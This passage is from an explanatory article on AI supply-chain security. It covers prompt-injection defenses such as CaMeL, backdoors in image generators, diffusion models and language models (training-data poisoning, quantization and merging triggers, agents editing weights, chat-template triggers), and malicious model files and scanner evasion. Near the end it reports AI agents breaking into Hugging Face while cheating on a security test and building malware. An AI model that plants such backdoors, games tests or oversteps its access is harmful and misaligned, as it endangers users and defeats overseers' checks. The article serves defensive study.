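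The Cline case also shows how hard it can be to tell what an agent is able to do. Permission to read source code and edit issues sounds fairly safe, and the shared cache was easy to overlook. Cline has since removed the assistant and plans to give any future ones read-only access with no ability to run commands. It also no longer uses the cache in programs that handle publishing credentials.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do. An assistant that can only read and label issues can't test whether a reported bug is real. Many companies can reasonably accept that limit, but a coding agent that can't run code would be much less useful. Its owner can instead run it on an isolated machine without credentials or internet access, so that an injected command can steal little and can't send data out.

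### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, comes closest to the separation that parameterized queries provide. David C describes it as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through system design.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Ann the file she asked for in her last email. In CaMeL, one language model sees only this request and writes a short program to find Ann's last email, get the file name from it, and send her the file. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the file name. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks a set of rules, such as a rule that files may be sent only to people who already have permission to read them.

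If the email contains an instruction to forward all the user's messages to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can only return a file name. The program has no step for forwarding messages, and Ann's address came from the user. The attacker might still get the second model to name the wrong file, so the rules are still needed. If the software and the rules are correct, the protection does not depend on how persuasive the injected text is.

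This design takes more work than a filter. Someone has to write the rules, and a rule that is too strict blocks legitimate actions. It also suits some tasks much better than others. Sorting issues would be easy, because the second model could choose from a fixed list of labels, and an attacker could at worst cause a wrong label. But if a programmer asks an agent to fix whatever problem an issue describes, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the issue, which would remove the protection.

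The reviewer's assistant has to judge a text that the author wrote, so its judgment depends on untrusted text. CaMeL could stop a manuscript from making the assistant send emails or open other files, but it could not stop the assistant from praising a weak paper. The journal can remove hidden text before the file reaches the reviewer, and the reviewer can ask the model to look for specific errors rather than give an overall score. The reviewer still has to read the paper to know whether the praise is deserved.

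## Generators with hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model itself before the victim gets it, whereas instructions hidden in a web page or a manuscript affect a model only while it is processing them. The backdoored model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger, and then does something the attacker chose. If the card firm's image generator had a backdoor, one latent vector might produce an obscene picture while all the others produced ordinary cards.

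Rawat and colleagues define the attack by two aims, target fidelity and stealth. Target fidelity means that the altered generator G* produces the attacker's target when the latent vector z is a trigger. Stealth means that G* produces the same kind of output as an uncompromised generator when z comes from the prior.

In the simplest case, a single vector triggers a single target picture. A backdoor can also contain a second generator. Rawat and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits to draw clothes whenever the first 50 of its 100 latent numbers were zero. A random draw from a normal prior has essentially no chance of meeting that condition.

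### One loss and three methods

An attacker could crudely add a branch to the software that returns the target if z is the trigger and otherwise runs the original generator. This meets both of the attacker's aims perfectly, and nobody who sees only the outputs could find the branch, but anyone with the model file can see it. Adding bad pictures to the training data also works poorly. The pictures had to make up at least 10% of the data before the generator reproduced them reasonably well, and by then it also produced them in normal use.

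Rawat and colleagues' own methods train the generator to minimize

L = L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity

For a single trigger z_t and target x_t, the fidelity term is ‖G*(z_t) − x_t‖², the squared difference between the output and the target. Raising its coefficient λ brings the triggered output closer to the target but disturbs normal output more. On small image generators, any λ from 1 to 100 worked, probably because 2.3 million weights have ample capacity to store one extra image.

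The three methods differ mainly in the stealth term. When the attacker trains a generator from scratch, this term is the generator's ordinary training loss, so the attacker needs the training data, computing power and skill to train one.

In retraining with distillation, the attacker retrains a copy, G*, of a finished generator, G. The stealth term in the training loss is the average of ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖² over random latent vectors z, which penalizes any difference between the two generators' outputs. The attacker needs no training data because G can produce as many examples as they want.

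Retraining with expansion keeps all the original weights unchanged and adds new neurons to some of the layers. In a middle layer, the weight matrix has the original weights in the top left corner, the new ones in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so the old and new neurons compute separately. The last expanded layer adds their results together. The new neurons learn to contribute almost nothing when the input is an ordinary vector, and to change the normal picture into the target when the input is the trigger.

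The last two methods take little work because the original developer has already trained the generator. The attacker only has to preserve what it can do and add one exception for the trigger.

### A search for the devil's face

Rawat and colleagues hid a picture of a devil's face in generators of handwritten digits. To look for it, they drew a million random latent vectors and noted the output closest to the face. They also ran an optimization much like an attacker's latent search. The table gives squared distances from the face for a GAN, so a value near zero means a nearly perfect copy.

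| Generator | Output at the trigger | Closest of a million random outputs | Closest output found by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 1,820.4 | 820.6 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.156 | 882.0 | 0.098 |
| Retrained with distillation | 0.008 | 1,814.1 | 0.002 |
| Retrained with expansion | 0.407 | 1,814.1 | 815.5 |

Random sampling never produced an output close to the target devil. For the two retrained generators, the closest output was about as far from the target as a clean generator's closest output.

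A backdoor in an ordinary neural network always responds to more than its exact trigger, because vectors very close to the trigger produce nearly the same picture. But even a large region of triggering vectors can be practically impossible to find by random sampling. Suppose a generator takes 128 latent numbers from a standard normal prior and shows the target picture whenever all 128 are positive. Each number is positive with probability 1/2, so the chance per sample is 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. At a billion samples per second, the first hit would take about 10^22 years on average.

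Optimization recovered the devil's face from the first two altered generators but not from the expanded one, where the result (815.5) was nearly the same as for a clean generator (820.6). It also failed on an expanded GAN trained on small color photographs. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the separation between old and new neurons leaves almost no gradient for the optimization to follow. Optimization did find the target in an expanded VAE, which had far fewer weights.

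A more basic limitation of the search is that the defender must know roughly what to look for. A card firm that searches for devils may not find a hate symbol. A defender with no suspected target can search for outputs that differ as much as possible from normal ones, but this is a vaguer goal.

The expanded generators had a different weakness, which anyone could see by inspecting the weights. The researchers had doubled the size of the layers, so half the entries in a middle layer were zeros, arranged in large blocks. An attacker could shuffle the neurons to break up the blocks, but the zeros would remain.

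### A stop sign in a face generator

Rawat and colleagues also attacked two larger generators. The first, WaveGAN, produced one-second excerpts of piano music by Bach. They chose ten triggers and made each produce a drum sound. Distillation and expansion reproduced the drum about equally well, but distillation changed the normal music roughly 2,000 times as much as expansion did, measured by squared difference.

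The second was StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces. Abdal and colleagues had used it to produce images of other things by giving each of its 18 layers a separate list of numbers. A user who controls only z can't do this, but someone who publishes the model can. Rawat and colleagues found 18 lists that produced a stop sign, then replaced the step that normally copies one list to every layer with a trainable layer. This layer outputs the 18 stop sign lists when z is the trigger, and 18 nearly identical lists otherwise.

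The attack took less than a day on one GPU, compared with about 41 days for the original training. The stop sign had visible flaws in the middle but was easy to recognize. Across 10,000 random faces, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average, which a user would probably not notice.

The new layer added 4.7 million weights, about 18% of the original number, with no suspicious blocks of zeros. Rawat and colleagues conclude that searching for the target by optimization seems to be the only way to detect this backdoor. That is true for someone who has nothing to compare the model with, but StyleGAN's design is public, so a careful user could notice a layer of weights where the original has only a copying step.

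### Diffusion models that spoil training data

Earlier backdoors in diffusion models usually required control over the victim's starting noise. Aiken and colleagues designed TEMPO-Diffusion to work without that control. The trigger is a small pattern that ordinary random noise sometimes resembles, so the model produces bad pictures at a rate the attacker can influence in advance. On a collection of German road signs, a 4-by-4-pixel trigger led to bad pictures about 15% of the time, and an 8-by-8-pixel trigger about 1%.

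The intended victim is a company that uses the generator to make training data, such as images for a classifier that reads road signs. The attacker picks one class, such as one type of sign, and trains the model to react to the pattern only when someone requests that class and only during a chosen part of the denoising process. Patterns that appeared early or midway worked much better than late ones, presumably because the last steps can refine details but not change what the picture shows.

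Aiken and colleagues used a magenta square as the sign of a bad picture because software can easily count it. They ran tests on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), German road signs (GTSRB) and their own set of Canadian and American road signs (CALISA). In one variant, a request for the chosen class sometimes returned a picture of any class, with the square on it. In another, the picture showed the correct class but had the square. The researchers then trained classifiers on the generated pictures and added the square to test pictures. The table shows how often the classifiers assigned these test pictures to the chosen class when the training pictures were generated with DDIM, the faster sampling method.

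| Collection | Any class: share of bad pictures | Any class: classifier fooled | Correct class: share of bad pictures | Correct class: classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 11.7% | 69.4% | 10.2% | 49.2% |
| GTSRB | 7.8% | 79.0% | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| CALISA | 14.8% | 96.5% | 13.3% | 28.6% |

Classifiers trained on clean synthetic data made this mistake 1% to 11% of the time. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of CALISA's 40 classes. In the best result, about 150 bad pictures among these 40,000 were enough to fool the classifier almost every time. The poisoned classifiers lost at most 2.2 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary road signs, so a standard test would not reveal the problem.

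The attack's designers also tried to make a classifier confuse one particular class with another while classifying everything else correctly, but the square caused errors on other classes too. Aiken and colleagues say such narrow attacks don't work yet.

This attack is also much easier to notice than one that produces a devil's face from a single input vector, because it has to produce bad pictures regularly. If 13.3% of the pictures of one sign have a magenta square, someone who looks at 20 of them has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one square. A real attacker would choose something subtler, such as a sticker or a small scratch, and the victim would then have to know which detail is suspicious.

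Aiken and colleagues tested one automated defense, ELIJAH, which uses optimization to reconstruct a trigger from the model. At its original setting, it failed in all 15 attempts on CIFAR10 but succeeded in all 15 on GTSRB and 12 of 15 on CALISA. Success meant only that the reconstructed trigger produced bad pictures more often than chance. The researchers knew which class to examine, but a real defender would have to try them all. Checking the 40 classes of CALISA, with five attempts per class and 512 pictures per attempt, would require generating and inspecting 102,400 pictures.

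### Poisoned documents in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where attackers can also publish documents. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as the data grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They aimed to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text everywhere else.

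The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. One likely reason the number needed doesn't grow with model size is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The clean text also provides no training signal to unlearn the trigger if the phrase never occurs there.

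An attacker can probably get documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one well-known training collection. But producing gibberish is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

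In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned text was meant to make the agents download and run a script from the attacker's server when they saw the trigger. Because the attacker can replace the script at any time, the same backdoor could later serve a different purpose.

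One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which could occur in an honest user's own request. With the path trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, which would be about 8% per attempt if all requests were equally vulnerable. The two smaller models ran it at least once for 51.9% and 13.1% of requests. With the punctuation trigger, the largest model did so for only 10.5%.

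The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command. Others stated, in the style of a technical manual or a forum answer, that the command belongs with that kind of path. The statements worked far better, with 92.7% against 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a learned way of responding more easily than a learned fact. Plain statements are also harder for a filter to spot.

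The two studies suggest that harmful behavior takes many more documents than gibberish does. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 documents and the rare punctuation, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but a rate that low might be enough for an attacker who can reach millions of users.

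### Fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Most people use a derivative, so it matters whether a trigger survives the changes they make. A simple approximation helps to explain when fine-tuning removes one. Let the backdoor loss be low when the model responds to the trigger as the attacker wants. After one small step of ordinary training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g · g_b)

where g is the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and η is the step size. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays about as strong as it was.

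*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation to study models that already have a backdoor before agent training. Fine-tuning on examples weakened the backdoors most, but some attacks still worked after the reinforcement learning that followed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attack's success rate was low before fine-tuning and 92.0% after it, probably because their raw model had not yet learned to take part in a conversation and so could not act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean web text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Clean training therefore helps, but nobody can predict how much is enough.

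Some backdoors activate only when the user changes the model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refuses harmful requests until someone merges it with another model. Before any change, the attack succeeded 0% of the time, with or without the trigger. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the success rate to only 0.8%, but quantization to 8 bits, which many people use to save memory, raised it to 91.7% with the trigger and 72.5% without it.

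Quantization can activate hidden behavior in a generator because it rounds every weight. Suppose three weights of 1.4, 1.4 and −2.8 are added to a score. Their sum is zero, so they don't change the score. Rounded to whole numbers, they become 1, 1 and −3, which lower the score by 1. An attacker can look for weights whose effects cancel at full precision but not after rounding.

These attacks have drawbacks for the attacker. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) tested four models with about a billion weights each. The altered language models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on a general knowledge test at full precision, which a buyer might notice. The attack also weakened when the victim used a different rounding method from the one the attacker had planned for. One translation model then kept about 55% of the backdoor's effect, and another kept about 6%. Still, a user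 should test the exact file they intend to run, because a test of the full-precision original may miss the problem.

### AI agents that edit weights

All these methods require some training. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors by changing weights directly. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. They targeted five open models that take images as input and answer in text, including three that companies can use to filter out unsafe images.

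The agents had no internet access and were not allowed to use gradients. They studied the weights, formed a hypothesis about how a signal might travel through the network, edited some weights and tested the result. They often reused barely active neurons so that normal answers would not change. At the same time, they designed the trigger, a faint pattern that shifts each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels.

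With the trigger, the filters accepted 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. The agents changed as few as three in every million weights, and the attack cost less than $30 per model. Accuracy on normal images barely changed. Although the researchers had described the task to the agents as harmless editing, safety filters stopped Mythos 5.2 on one of the targets.

Dabholkar and colleagues also had an agent inspect the weights, and it flagged every altered model and none of the clean ones. This is promising because the agent didn't need to know the trigger. But the test covered few models, and the attacking agents apparently were not told to hide their edits from an inspector. An attacker could run the same inspection and keep editing until the model passed.

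### Backdoors in chat templates

An attacker can also change the chat template instead of the weights. The template is a small program that arranges the developer's instructions and the user's messages into one sequence of tokens. It can contain conditions, such as "if the user's message includes this phrase, add this instruction". The user never sees the added instruction, and the model treats it as coming from the developer.

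Attackers have an opportunity because developers usually release full-size models and other people compress them for home computers. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the weights and the chat template in one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.8 million such files on Hugging Face. Someone who republishes a model can plant a hidden trigger by adding fewer than ten lines to a template that may already have hundreds.

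Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. They asked each one factual questions with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger, which was an ordinary request for precision. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, though the answers were still fluent and plausible. With only one of the two, accuracy barely changed. A second backdoor made models include a link of the attacker's choice in about 90% of answers, or 81% when the link was hidden in the formatting.

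Fogel and colleagues ran three of the models in four different programs, and the success rate differed between programs by less than 5% on average. This makes sense because each program runs the template before the model starts to compute. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the template adds its instruction after the developer's own.

The consequences are worse for agents. In one demonstration, a shopping agent used an altered template that reacted to the words on a payment form. In all four trials on a test website, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three tasks that did not involve a payment.

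Defenses against prompt injection did little because they examine text from users, websites and tools, not the template. One defense reduced the attack's success rate on a small Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its normal tasks.

But a template is readable text, so this backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights. A user can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues warn that this would raise many false alarms because companies often customize templates for good reasons. That is a problem for large companies, but the card firm could use the developer's template instead of the one in the file. Hugging Face could also check each new template once. The 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 different templates, which a small team could read in a few months.

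### What a clean test result proves

A test that finds no backdoor rules out only the kinds it would have detected. A million normal-looking random outputs are good evidence against a backdoor like TEMPO-Diffusion, provided that someone can recognize a bad picture, but almost no evidence against a backdoor that activates only when an attacker sends a trigger.

Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors. A detector that finds 90% of the backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models would flag 1,089 models, of which only 90, or about 8%, have a backdoor. About one in 9,900 of the models that pass would have a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. But if attackers can run the detector and publish only models that usually pass, it might find just 10% of the backdoors. About one in 1,100 of the models that pass would then have a backdoor, which is close to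 the rate without a test.

A user can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Rawat and colleagues suggest training a suspect generator to reproduce its own normal output, in the hope of erasing everything else it can produce. They also tried switching off the half of the neurons in one layer that were least active on random inputs. This spoiled the devil's face in the generators altered by their three methods and left the digits mostly intact, but it did not remove the target from a generator altered by an older method. They call the experiment preliminary.

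Knowing where a model comes from avoids many of these difficulties. If its hash matches the original developer's hash, that rules out any kind of tampering by whoever republished it. The developer could still have trained it on poisoned data without knowing. The card firm can limit the damage by generating latent vectors from its own random seed. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, because this works whatever the trigger is.

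### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers planted all the backdoors described here, mostly in private copies of models. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them all. The site's security scan of one of them raised no warning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. The uploads show that an attacker could publish such a model, but not that anyone has.

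The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that such models are rare. A well-made backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and if a coding model then inserts a security hole, the programmer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. But attackers usually prefer simple methods, and training a backdoor into a generator takes more skill than sending a phishing email. Altering a chat template takes only a few lines of text and no training, so it is probably the most likely of these methods to appear in a real attack.

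## Model files that run an attacker's code

Instead of using a backdoor to change what a model produces, an attacker can publish a model that targets the computer that loads it. Such a model doesn't have to work. In November 2026, a Hugging Face account published a "model" that had no weights, only files designed to steal passwords and keys. If the card firm loaded a model like this, the attacker could steal the customers' photos and the firm's adapter before anyone noticed that the model produced nothing.

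### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects to a file, and PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, uses it to save models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, such as "make a list", "add this number" or "call this function with these values". Function calls have a legitimate use in rebuilding a table of weights. The file names a function that builds the table and lists the values to pass to it, including the table's shape and number type.

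Whoever makes a pickle file chooses which functions Python calls when loading it. An attacker can choose one that runs an operating-system command. The command then runs while the file is loading, with all the permissions of the person who loaded it. The file can still contain a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 common formats by whether a file can carry code:

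| Format | Can loading run code? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| pickle, marshal, joblib, dill, cloudpickle | Yes | Python can rebuild any kind of object |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint, TFLite, HDF5 | Sometimes | A model can include custom operations or layers that contain code |
| GGUF, ONNX | No known way | The format allows only predefined operations |
| safetensors, JSON, MsgPack, NPY/NPZ | No known way | The format holds only data |

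Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights. The weights follow, and the loading software copies them into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading software to run code.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has also loaded pickle files by default in a restricted mode that permits only the functions needed to rebuild weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that this mode blocks the malicious pickle files from one of the November attacks. People who run an older version or turn the restriction off are still exposed.

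Neither change protects the whole model, because a safetensors file holds only weights. The model also needs a configuration file, often a chat template and sometimes its own program code. Spectrum Security, quoted by the Hong Kong news site HK01, warns that attackers can still tamper with these separate files.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with Picklescan, a program that checks them against a list of dangerous functions. According to the security company ReversingLabs, researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found other functions that could run code but were not on the list. PyTorch's restricted mode avoids this problem by allowing only functions on an approved list.

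Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that passed Hugging Face's scans and apparently stayed online for more than eight months. Each opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. Whoever made them had damaged the pickle file just after the malicious part. Python runs the file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage. Picklescan reported an error at the damaged point but did not report the dangerous functions before it. The models were also compressed in an unusual format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a real attack. Hugging Face has since improved how Picklescan handles damaged files.

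A more basic problem is that a function's name reveals little about its purpose. A script that downloads a file might be fetching a model's vocabulary or a virus. Zhao and colleagues criticize existing scanners for relying on function names, which leads to both missed attacks and false alarms. Their tool, MalHug, also traces how data moves through the code, so it can distinguish a script that only reads a password file from one that also sends the contents to a server.

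### Models that come with their own code

Some models can't run without extra code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that a configuration file could fully describe early neural networks because they consisted of standard layers. But if a developer invents a new way for a language model to track word order, the standard software can't compute it. The developer then publishes Python files along with the weights so that users don't have to write that code themselves.

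In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a model's configuration file can tell the software to load these Python files. By default, the software stops with an error that names the file the user should inspect. The user can then set a switch called `trust_remote_code` to "true" and try again. This lets the code do anything the user's other programs can do, including reading passwords, because the switch can't limit the code to adding the new layer.

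Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs. This was only about 2% of the total, since Hugging Face alone had some 2.1 million models at the time. Most users could leave the switch off and still run almost any model. But the exceptions include popular models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the study gives as an example of a model that people load with the switch on. Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what the switch permits.

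An attacker can copy a good model, change its code and publish the result as an improved version, or take over a trusted developer's account. They can also replace the files in a local cache, which leaves no sign of the attack in the original repository.

### The gap between the check and the load

The switch works only if the software checks the same code it later runs. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws that broke this rule in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators. People downloaded the library more than 8.1 million times in July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

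When loading a model, Diffusers first downloaded the configuration file and checked whether the model needed custom code. If not, it sent a second request for the remaining files, read the configuration again and loaded whatever it specified, without repeating the check. If the model's owner added malicious code between the two requests, Diffusers ran it even if the user had disabled custom code.

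In Zaban and Shani's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. That is too short to target a particular person, but many people download a popular model. Suppose 100,000 people a day download a model for the first time, or about 1.2 per second. Each time the attacker switches to the malicious version, an average of about 0.35 people will be between the two requests, so ten switches would catch three or four people. Anyone who starts after a switch gets the normal error message, so the attacker would have to switch back quickly. People who already have all the files locally are safe because Diffusers makes no second request.

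The other flaws didn't depend on timing. In one, the loading step converted a missing file name to the word "None" and looked for a file called None.py, which the check ignored. An attacker could put code in that file and still return a working image generator. In another, the user loaded the model from one repository and its code from a second, but Diffusers checked only the first repository's list of files. In two more, the model was already on the user's computer, so Diffusers skipped the check, which was part of the download step.

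Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in version 0.38.0, almost three months before Zaban and Shani published their report. The new version runs the check at the point where it loads the code. Zaban and Shani report no attacks that used the flaws.

They also found a similar problem in Transformers that affects people who have already approved a model's code. The software sometimes downloads a newer version of the code than the one it first found. It prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

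### Names that mislead

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The page had instructions to download the files and run a script, which installed a program that steals data from Windows computers. The program stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and session cookies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. A session cookie keeps a person logged in to a website, so a thief who has it may not need the password or the code from the victim's phone.

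The Hacker News reported that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the figures almost certainly inflated. Even real downloads did no harm unless the person also ran the script, so there could be far fewer victims than downloads. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script.

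The victims of this attack started the program themselves, so it needed neither a pickle file nor the trust_remote_code switch. Visitors could have noticed from its name that the account wasn't OpenAI's. But "Open-OSS" is a plausible name for a company that also publishes open models, and the high download count made the page look trustworthy.

Attacks that reuse an abandoned account name are harder to notice than those that rely on typing errors. Suppose a university group renames its account, and a stranger registers the old name and publishes a model there under the original title. Programs that still use the old address would download the stranger's model. Zhao and colleagues mention this method, known as AI Jacking, and the use of leaked access tokens to publish from a respected account.

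### A dataset that attacked the hub

Model hubs also open files that strangers upload. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent used two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, one in a loader that ran remote code and one in how the software handled a template in a configuration file. OpenAI (2026) later found that its own models had carried out the break-in while trying to cheat on a security test.

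*When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026), by the director of the group that maintains the HDF5 format, explains how the agent read private files on Hugging Face's server. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file on the same computer. The agent uploaded HDF5 files that referred to private files on the server, and when the server opened the uploads, it returned the private files' contents. One of the private files held the program's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The format worked as its designers intended, and no code from the HDF5 files ran, because the agent ran its code through the template weakness.

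A format that can't run code can still leak data if it can refer to other files. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had changed any public model or dataset.

### Three attackers in November 2026

On November 24, an account published a fake version of a small Llama model. ThreatRoundup, which summarizes a report by the security company JFrog, says that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the fake model. JFrog doesn't know who was directing the agent.

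The files could run the same kind of theft in three ways: through custom Python code, which needed the trust_remote_code switch; through pickle files; and through a chat template. Chat templates use Jinja, a small programming language. Some programs run them without restrictions, which lets a template access Python functions outside it. The Transformers library blocks this, but some software that serves models to many users does not.

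The stolen data went to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that blocks unknown websites would probably still allow connections to Hugging Face, because its servers download models from there. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access keys. Five hours later, the same account returned under another name with the model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, and a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

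Two other accounts also used chat templates, a method of attack that until then had mainly appeared in researchers' demonstrations. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of a scan by Malspark, a security project. The account Mir2k had uploaded two language models in GGUF format, each with a Windows program hidden after the last table of weights. Software for running these models never reads that part of the file, so the program does nothing on its own. On November 26, Mir2k changed the templates to make the models begin every answer with a command. Pasting the command into a terminal would unpack and start the hidden program, giving the attacker control of the computer.

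An account called timdedid targeted AI agents instead. Its three models had templates that added a false instruction when the user's message contained a phrase as common as "What is". An agent with permission to run commands could then download and run the attacker's script without the user doing anything.

In Malspark's tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. The five models had 2,428 downloads when Malspark published its findings and 2,807 at a later count. Perhaps few of these downloads led to an infection, because Mir2k's victims had to paste a command and timdedid's victims had to connect the model to an agent that could run commands. When Faisal wrote, Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but a copy of one of timdedid's was still available from Ollama, another source of models for home computers.

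### How common malicious models are

Estimates differ enormously, mainly because the studies searched for different things:

| Count | Models covered | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 | 91 malicious | 1 in 7,700 |
| Malspark, all public repositories | 3,273,389 | 5 malicious | 1 in 655,000 |
| Malspark, GGUF repositories only | 226,310 | 5 malicious | 1 in 45,000 |
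| Protect AI | More than 4 million | 51,700 flagged | 1 in 77 |

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for over three months at Ant Group, a financial technology company, on a copy of Hugging Face. They also found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. For models, MalHug examined only pickle-type files and one kind of layer in HDF5 files, so it would have missed malicious Python files that came with safe weights. Some of the 91 models may have been uploaded without harmful intent. JFrog suspects that security researchers uploaded some of the malicious models it found earlier, although those models opened a connection to the victim's machine.

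Malspark's scan probably covered only GGUF repositories, although Faisal reports that it covered every public repository, which would make malicious models extremely rare. All five malicious models it found were GGUF files, and the scanner that Malspark released examines only that format. The safer estimate is therefore a rate of one in 45,000 for GGUF repositories alone.

The scan also covered only one day, November 26, so it missed the 13 repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. The five models had been online for less than a week. If five such models are online at any time and each stays up for a week, attackers publish about 260 a year.

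The security company Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues, according to The Next Web (2026). An issue is only a reason to look more closely, and a harmless model can have several. Protect AI's total is larger than the number of public repositories in November, so it probably includes deleted models or several versions of the same model.

These counts exclude pages that only lead visitors to malware elsewhere. In late November, attackers created at least 3,501 demo pages on Hugging Face that advertised fake cheats for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. These pages far outnumber the malicious models in the two scans, but they mostly endanger people who want game cheats.

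If one in 7,700 models is malicious, a company that loads 20 randomly chosen models a year would load a malicious one about once in 385 years. A service that automatically tests 1,000 new models a day would load one about every eight days. People don't choose models at random, so their risk varies. A company that uses only well-known developers' official accounts probably faces a much lower risk, while someone who tries whatever is trending might have installed the fake Privacy Filter.

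### What each defense stops

| Defense | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code hidden in the weights file | Custom code, templates, scripts that the user runs |
| Leaving trust_remote_code off | Python files that come with a model, if the check works | Unsafe pickle files, templates, scripts that the user runs |
| Pinned version | Later changes, including those by a thief or a name's new owner | Anything malicious in the chosen version |
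| Hash from the original developer | Altered copies | A dishonest developer |
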